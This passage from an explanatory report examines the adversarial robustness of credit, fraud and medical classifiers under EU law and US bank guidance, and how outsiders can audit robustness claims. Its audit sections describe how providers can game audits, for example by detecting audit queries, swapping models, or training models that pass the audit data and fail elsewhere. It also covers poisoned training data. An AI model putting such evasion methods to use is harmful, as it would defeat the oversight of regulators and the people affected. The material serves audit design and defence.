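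The same excuse could hide an attack. If the classifier reads 1,000 images, it should get about 60 wrong. If someone tampers with ten that it would have read correctly, so that it misreads those too, the total rises to about 70. Chance alone would produce 70 or more errors about one time in ten, so the total would not reveal the attack.

Cooper and colleagues add that an error people once accepted as inevitable can become a sign of negligence as tools improve. This may already apply to some credit models. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, adversarial training made one network far more robust without reducing its ordinary accuracy. A lender that still used the ordinary version would struggle to argue that a successful attack was unavoidable.

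### Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both, while a hospital that buys a scan classifier is usually only a deployer.

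Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides the article into eight requirements, six of which address risks specific to AI. Paragraph 4 covers accidents and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and requires systems to be resilient to outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and "adversarial examples or model evasion". These measures can include detecting and responding to attacks, so a provider does not have to rely on a robust model alone.

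The Act's wording can confuse both researchers and lawyers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers usually put them under robustness. A supervisor who asks a provider for "robustness" results might therefore receive only tests with random noise.

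Nolte and colleagues also note that Article 15 doesn't define robustness or say how much a system needs. Only the paragraph on accidents includes the words "as possible", so read literally, the duty to resist attacks is stricter than the duty to withstand accidents. But even the record CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack, so hardly any image classifier could meet an absolute duty.

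The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, support a milder reading. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) cites recital 74, which ties the required level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That phrase is still open to interpretation. On CIFAR-10, the record accuracy under attack is about 20 points above the average for adversarially trained models, and either figure could be considered the state of the art.

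Another difficulty is that Article 15 regulates systems, while most research tests models. In the Gmail study, other checks would have stopped many of the files that fooled the file-type model. A model's score can therefore make a whole system look weaker or stronger than it is.

It is also unclear what counts as an attack. The loan applicant who pays off debt with a secret loan from a relative submits only true figures. A court might see this as exploiting a weakness in the system or as presenting a favourable record.

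### Documents, logs and explanations

The Act also requires providers to tell deployers about a system's robustness in the instructions for use. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists metrics and their limitations as examples of this information. But the provider can choose the metric, so it could truthfully report high accuracy under attack for a very small perturbation budget. A buyer could not interpret that figure without knowing the budget.

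Providers must also prepare technical documentation that shows the authorities how the system complies. It must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, which makes it harder for anyone to avoid responsibility because many people were involved. Providers also need written agreements that set out what information and technical access their suppliers will give them. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds on a free classifier such as Magika may therefore have no contract that entitles it to the supplier's help.

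The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most of these systems, the Act does not expressly require a copy of the exact input behind each decision. Without that input, an investigator can't rerun the model to check whether a small change to the input altered the answer.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a similar right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a refused mobile phone contract that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the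 procedure it actually applied. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

A fragile model can make such an explanation accurate but useless. With the fragile model in the earlier lending example, the smallest change that would have led to approval was for the applicant's stated and taxed incomes to diverge, which an honest applicant cannot arrange. With the robust model, the applicant had to earn more.

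### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

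The Act's categories leave out several of the systems discussed so far.

| System | Position under the AI Act | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Pricing of life and health insurance | Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Scan classifier sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
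| Payment firm's fraud filter | Exempt from the credit-scoring category | Not applicable |
| Malware scanner or network monitor | Usually in no high-risk category | Usually not applicable |

The exemptions matter because fraud and malware filters face deliberate attacks every day. A payment firm may still have duties under data protection and financial law, but Article 15 does not require its fraud filter to withstand adversarial examples.

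The postponement applies to the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set the duties for them. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that the postponed part classifies as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use this right before December 2027.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could encourage a lender to keep an old model unchanged even when the data has shifted and the model needs an update. Routine retraining might not count as a significant design change, but it can greatly change how many of a model's answers a verifier can certify, as Le and Cao found by changing only the random seed.

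### Technical standards

The Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examined what the available standards offer on robustness.

At that time, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. It surveys ways to assess neural networks but doesn't cover the other kinds of model that many credit and fraud systems use. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, a definition no real system could literally satisfy. Tamponi and colleagues add that copyright restricts access to standards, so someone refused credit may be unable to read the standard that the lender claims to meet.

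ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which include neural-network verifiers. Tamponi and colleagues expected part 3 of the series, still in development in 2025, to contain tests and metrics. They doubted that another general document could give enough detail for systems as different as a scan classifier and a credit model.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, gives governments and companies a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences, and its use is voluntary. It identifies adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most resilient kinds of defence against evasion.

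None of these documents sets a minimum robust accuracy or certified radius. ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to a test method, but its user still has to decide which property to prove and for which inputs.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a standard must specify what should stay stable and which changes the system should withstand. Both depend on how the system is used. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may tolerate extra false alarms, so a robustness test should check whether the system still detects thieves when conditions change. A filter that selects videos for children should instead prioritize letting through only safe ones, even if it rejects some harmless videos.

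One proposal is to combine general standards for shared terms, separate standards for each sector, and a public repository of tests to which providers could contribute. The repository could keep up with research better than a fixed standard, but a provider might propose a test that its own model passes. An independent party would have to check the proposed tests, because a model can do well on a test and still be vulnerable. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence did well on a standard test before a stronger attack broke it.

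The Omnibus also provides another route to compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. But one condition is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so providers cannot use this route to find out what that level is.

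### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

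Suppose an attacker tampers with a scan, causing a hospital's classifier to miss a tumour and the patient's treatment to start too late. A court deciding whether the classifier was defective must consider relevant product safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. If a defect contributed to the harm, the attacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.

The patient is unlikely to have the evidence, but if the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that a defect is likely.

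A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak if the defect were vulnerability to a common kind of adversarial example, because researchers have published work on adversarial examples since 2013.

The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. A customer with a wrongly frozen account or a refused loan would usually need another legal basis for a claim. It also places most duties on manufacturers, so a patient who believes the hospital used the classifier carelessly would have to rely on other national law.

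### Bank models in the United States

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of using models in banking (Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7). They told banks to have each model challenged by people who had not built it, and to monitor it after deployment. They also recommended checking how small changes in the inputs affect the output, because an unexpectedly large effect can indicate an unstable model.

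This check resembles a robustness test, but its value depends on how the bank chooses the changes. Random changes usually move a score much less than an attack of the same size, so a bank that tried only random changes could declare a fragile model stable. The 2011 guidance set no perturbation budget or pass mark. Supervisors can replace guidance without new legislation, so a bank needs to check which version applies.

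### Duties without a measurable test

Supervisors can already check whether a provider has followed a process. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 with checks from audit manuals and research, such as whether the provider has tested extreme cases, monitors changes in the data, and has introduced faults to see how the system responds. These checks can identify a provider that did nothing, but they don't determine how much robustness is enough.

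The main gap for resistance to adversarial examples is the lack of a realistic list of changes an attacker could make. Image researchers at least share norm budgets, but those working on credit data or free text have no comparable agreement. Until a sector agrees on such a list, two providers can claim an "appropriate level" of robustness based on tests that have nothing in common.

Even with an agreed list, a failed attack would not prove that the system is resilient, and resilience often cannot be proved for large models. A supervisor could set a minimum accuracy under a specified attack, but would have to update the attack as researchers find better ones.

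Compliance with the duty to perform consistently throughout a system's life is even harder to test in advance. Robustness usually falls when the data changes, and the guarantees that cover such changes depend on knowing how large the changes will be. A provider can repeat its tests on recent data only after that data exists.

The right to an explanation has a similar gap. Nourelahi and colleagues found that common tests of whether an explanation reflects what a model used can contradict each other. A lender could therefore give every refused applicant a clear explanation with no agreed way to check whether it is true.

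## Can an outsider check a robustness claim and trace a failure?

An auditor's conclusions about a model's robustness depend on how much access the operator gives to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the tests that each level of access makes possible. The table applies this approach to a robustness claim.

| Access | Tests it adds | What the auditor can conclude |
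|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Attacks that need no gradients, and attacks designed on a similar model | A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one is weak evidence of robustness |
| Gradients | Projected gradient descent, adapted to the defence | A failed attack is better evidence, but still no proof |
| Weights | Verifiers, and tests of separate parts of the model | Some answers are provably stable |
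| Training data, code and internal test results | Checks on how the operator trained and tuned the model | Whether the operator's own scores deserve trust |

Attacking a model through queries is slow. An auditor who sees the model's scores can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each estimate takes 3,073 queries. A 500-step attack on one image would take about 1.5 million queries. More efficient estimation methods need fewer, but Casper and colleagues regard many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

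An auditor who can only query a system also can't test its parts separately. If a filter in front of the model blocks odd-looking inputs, the auditor's attacks may fail because of the filter, while an attacker who gets past the filter would face a fragile model.

Randomized smoothing is a partial exception, because an auditor can calculate its certificates from queries alone, as long as the operator bases decisions on the smoothed vote.

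*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Queries test the system itself, work for any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of wider access. The paper does not settle when an audit needs more access. Checking a robustness claim seems to be a clear case, because queries alone can rarely prove the claim.

Wider access increases the risk that a model's weights will leak. Anyone who obtains a fraud filter's weights can calculate the easiest way past it, and a competitor could copy the filter. Casper and colleagues think operators can reduce the risk of a leak to about the level they already accept from their own employees. An operator could run the auditor's programs on its own servers, so the weights never leave them. Auditors could also work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do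 at nuclear facilities, and follow confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. Remote access needs careful design, because an auditor who receives enough detail about the model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct the weights.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 payments at random, attacks each one and never changes the filter's answer. If the attacks could break a share p of all payments, the chance of this result would be

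(1 − p)^1,000.

This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.3%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that these attacks would break at most 0.3% of such payments. If one attack had succeeded, the limit would be about 0.47%.

Stronger attacks might break many more. In the re-test of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, the original attack found only 60% of the adversarial examples that were sure to exist. If the auditor's attack also finds 60%, the 0.3% limit rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5%. If it finds only 1%, the limit rises to 30%. For an unfamiliar defence, the auditor doesn't know which limit applies.

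A sound verifier removes this uncertainty. If it proves all 1,000 answers stable, at most 0.3% of such payments have an unstable answer, whatever method an attacker uses within the budget. But the result covers only the population the auditor sampled. If just ten of the 1,000 payments are fraudulent, proving all ten answers stable rules out only failure rates above 26% among fraudulent payments. The sample also does not cover next year's payments, which may differ.

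Repeated attempts make a pass even weaker evidence of robustness. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. If an operator submits 20 such models, each tested on a fresh sample, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A supervisor should therefore ask how many versions the operator submitted before the one that passed.

### Behaving well only for the auditor

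These calculations assume that the auditor tests the same model that customers use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes studies in which outside researchers could not rely on what online platforms gave them. The algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook. In other cases, researchers waited repeatedly for promised data, never received it, or received data with errors that undermined their published work. None of these cases concerned adversarial robustness, and some of the problems may have been accidental.

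A dishonest operator could easily recognise a robustness audit, because most attacks send many nearly identical inputs in a row. The operator could then switch to a more robust model or keep repeating the model's first answer.

To detect a switch, the auditor could send the same inputs through the audit channel and through ordinary customer accounts. If the two models disagree on 2% of inputs, 150 pairs of queries have a 95% chance of exposing the difference. But a robust model and a fragile one may agree on nearly all unaltered inputs, so the auditor would have to send attacked inputs through the customer accounts too, and use enough different accounts to avoid being recognised.

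An operator can also change the model after the audit while keeping its answers to the auditor's queries the same. This is hard to do with a formula as simple as the payment filter's, because a few well-chosen queries almost determine it. A large network can match the answers on every audited input and behave differently elsewhere. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) uses theory and experiments with tabular data to link the difficulty of an audit to the model's capacity, roughly the range of patterns it can fit. The paper concludes that an operator can always game a black-box audit of a large-capacity model without losing much accuracy. It recommends that regulators get more than query access or require certificates.

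### When the provider knows the test in advance

Cryptography can prevent a provider from switching models. The provider publishes a commitment, a string calculated from the model's weights and a random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the provider cannot later produce different weights that match it.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider's commitment to a model is of little use if the provider has already seen the audit data. The provider can train a decision tree on the audit inputs with their correct labels, add slightly altered copies of those inputs with wrong labels, and reverse labels in the rest of the training data. The tree then learns to answer correctly on the audit inputs and wrongly on most others. In one case, a model scored more than 99% on the audit data and less than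 30% on fresh data from the same source.

A proof that the provider followed the training procedure would not reveal the trick, since the provider did follow it. Two standard statistical tests for differences between the training and audit data also usually failed to detect it, because the provider could add copies of the audit data until the two sets looked alike.

Luck and colleagues tested audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy, but robustness audits have the same problem. A robustness test would catch the simplest version of their trick, because the model gives wrong answers right beside each audit input. A more careful provider could make the model stable around those inputs and fragile everywhere else. A verifier would then correctly certify every audited answer, but the certified share would be no evidence of robustness on other inputs.

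The remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh inputs at random. The provider then proves how the model performs on those inputs. Luck and colleagues calculated the sample sizes for an accuracy audit. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and accepts any model with an error rate of up to 7% on 10,000 fresh inputs. A model whose true error rate exceeds 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of being accepted. With 40,000 inputs, the auditor could accept models with a measured error rate of up to 6% and guarantee a true error rate of at most 7%.

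Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for private audits and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because their designers had proposed using public data sets. An auditor also can't safely reuse test data once a provider has seen much of it. Each new audit of a hospital's scan classifier, for example, would need newly labelled scans.

### Proving robustness without revealing the weights

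An auditor who needs a robustness certificate may still be unable to get the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof can help, because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that uses such proofs for robustness certificates.

The auditor and the provider first agree on an input, an L-infinity budget, the network's layout and the claim to be proved, for example that no change within the budget turns a 7 into a 1. The provider runs CROWN on the hidden network and commits to the weights and all the bounds it calculates. It then proves that each step of the calculation follows from the committed numbers.

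Repeating the whole calculation inside the proof would take a lot of computation, so for some steps PANDA checks only the result. In the first toy network, for example, CROWN's upper line for ReLU(x) was 0.5x + 0.25. At the two ends of the range, −0.5 and 0.5, this line equals 0 and 0.5, as ReLU does. Because the graph of ReLU never bends downwards, a line that meets it at both ends of the range cannot fall below it in between. The provider therefore only has to prove that the line meets the graph at those two points. For the lower line, it proves that the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0 or 1.

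Some networks use smooth S-shaped activation functions instead of ReLU. For these, it is enough to check four points: the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line. If the line were on the wrong side of the curve anywhere in the range, it would also be on the wrong side at one of these points. The check must not reveal whether the points of equal steepness lie inside the range, since that would leak information about the weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore found a single, slightly stricter condition that covers every case.

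| Network | Making one proof | Checking it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 128 neurons per hidden layer | 23 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 3 MB |
| Digits, three layers, 1,024 neurons per hidden layer | 102 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 9 MB |
| Digits, four layers, 1,024 neurons per hidden layer | 226 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 17 MB |
| The same, with an S-shaped activation function (tanh) | 334 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 32 MB |

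The four-layer networks have about 2.9 million parameters. FairProof, an earlier system that can also prove robustness, handles networks with only about 100 parameters, because its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. On the one small network tested on both systems, PANDA took about half as long to make the proof, though FairProof's proof was smaller and faster to check.

Each proof covers a single input. An audit of 1,000 digits on the four-layer ReLU network would take about 2.6 days of proving on one processor core and 2.7 hours of checking. A supervisor could run such an audit once a year, but a payment firm could not attach a proof like this to every decision. CROWN alone takes less than half a second per input on this network.

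These experiments do not yet amount to a usable audit. The timed software used simplified versions of the cryptographic methods, which do not fully hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the full versions would increase the proving time by only a small factor. PANDA also rounds the network's numbers to make the proof possible, so it proves a statement about the rounded calculation. Only experiments support applying the result to the original network. Azkaban, a system developed at about the same time, accounts for the rounding in its proofs, but it is slower and its proofs are larger.

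PANDA can't prove anything that plain CROWN can't. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, a more powerful verifier could not certify De Palma's adversarially trained teacher on any tested image, so PANDA would fail on those images too. PANDA suits fairly small networks trained for certification.

A certificate for a committed model also does not show that customers get answers from that model. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to check this for language models. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights of every layer and attaches to an answer a proof that those weights produced it. The design assumes that a dishonest provider may swap the model or secretly compress it to save money. According to the paper, checking only some of the layers saves time but does not give the same security guarantee.

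### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

Suppose the payment firm learns in June that its filter cleared a fraudulent payment in March. An investigator first has to reproduce the decision, and for that needs the exact input, the model version in use that day, its threshold and the software that ran it. Logging laws may not require the firm to keep the input.

After reproducing the mistake, the investigator has to find its cause. The fraudster may have altered the payment's data, or the payment may have looked honest without any alteration. The best evidence is an independent record of the true data. Suppose the log shows an amount of 0.65 and an account age of 0.95, which gives a score of −0.15, but the customer's bank reports an account age of 0.6. With the true age, the score is 0.2 and the filter flags the payment. The false age therefore caused the error, although the investigator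 still has to find out whether someone entered it on purpose.

Without an independent record, the evidence is much weaker. An attacker may stop altering a payment once it is no longer flagged, so attacked payments may tend to score just below the threshold. Suppose 80% of attacked payments score in that range, compared with 2% of ordinary errors, and attacks cause one error in 100. Then only 29% of the errors just below the threshold come from attacks.

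A series of failed attempts is more telling, because an attacker who can only query the filter may need to submit many similar payments before one gets through. The firm should therefore keep records of flagged payments as well as cleared ones. These records won't expose an attacker who has a copy of the model, as was possible with the published file-type model that Gmail used, because that attacker can search for a working input in private.

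The operator usually controls the logs and may want to hide a mistake. It could send the supervisor a cryptographic commitment to each day's log, so that later changes to an entry could be detected. This doesn't help if the operator never records the entry, though customers' receipts could expose some omissions. Keeping exact inputs means storing more personal data, so the operator needs to limit how long it keeps them.

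### Tracing the fault to the training data

The cause may instead be poisoned training data. Suppose 64 suppliers contributed records and one of them planted examples that train the filter to clear a particular kind of fraud. The investigator can retrain the filter without half of the suppliers. If the fault disappears, the culprit is among those left out; otherwise, it is among the rest. Halving the suspects six times leaves one supplier.

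This search only works if the operator has kept the training data and recorded who supplied each part. Retraining with a different random seed may change the filter's output for a borderline payment, so the investigator has to repeat each round several times. The search can also mislead if two suppliers planted the same examples, because removing only one supplier's data leaves the fault in place.

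The problem is harder in federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, point out that when participants' data differ greatly, honest updates can look like outliers, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. An honest hospital with unusual patients could therefore come under suspicion.

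Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records with a cryptographic key before a provider trains on them. They propose this mainly to stop a provider from secretly duplicating records, but the signatures would also help an investigator find where a planted record came from. They leave an efficient design to future work.

### Testing tools and everyday practice

An auditor also needs software that still works. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 free tools for testing robustness. On 21 January 2026, only five had received a change to their main code in the previous 180 days, 22 had not, and the owner of one had closed it to changes. The inactive tools included AutoAttack, the basis of the RobustBench scores, which last changed in 2023. CleverHans was also inactive, although it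 had the most GitHub stars of any tool in the study.

By the study's estimate, half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years of their first code, and 30% are still active after five years. Nearly four-fifths of the tools came from universities, where work on a tool may end with the research project that funded it.

An inactive tool can still be useful. A standard test such as AutoAttack should change rarely so that scores from different years remain comparable. The danger is that the software it depends on changes, or that researchers publish stronger attacks that nobody adds. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that audit records include the tool's exact version and the software it ran with. Their list covers mainly attack and testing tools and omits the verifier α,β-CROWN, so it doesn't show how well developers maintain verifiers.

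There is less evidence on why organisations leave defences unused. In Scaramuzza's small survey, the chatbot's developers relied on repeated tests and large benchmarks, which took considerable expertise and money, but they still did not know when the system's performance was good enough. They named topics but no specific papers when asked which research had shaped their understanding of reliability. Their answers concern reliability in general and provide little evidence about banks or hospitals.

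Technical obstacles probably contribute. When Sharma and colleagues tried to combine published defences, they found that these were often built for a particular data set, network design and software version. Some ran correctly but produced only a final score, with no altered data or model to pass to the next step. A payment firm that wanted to use such a defence would have to rebuild part of it first.
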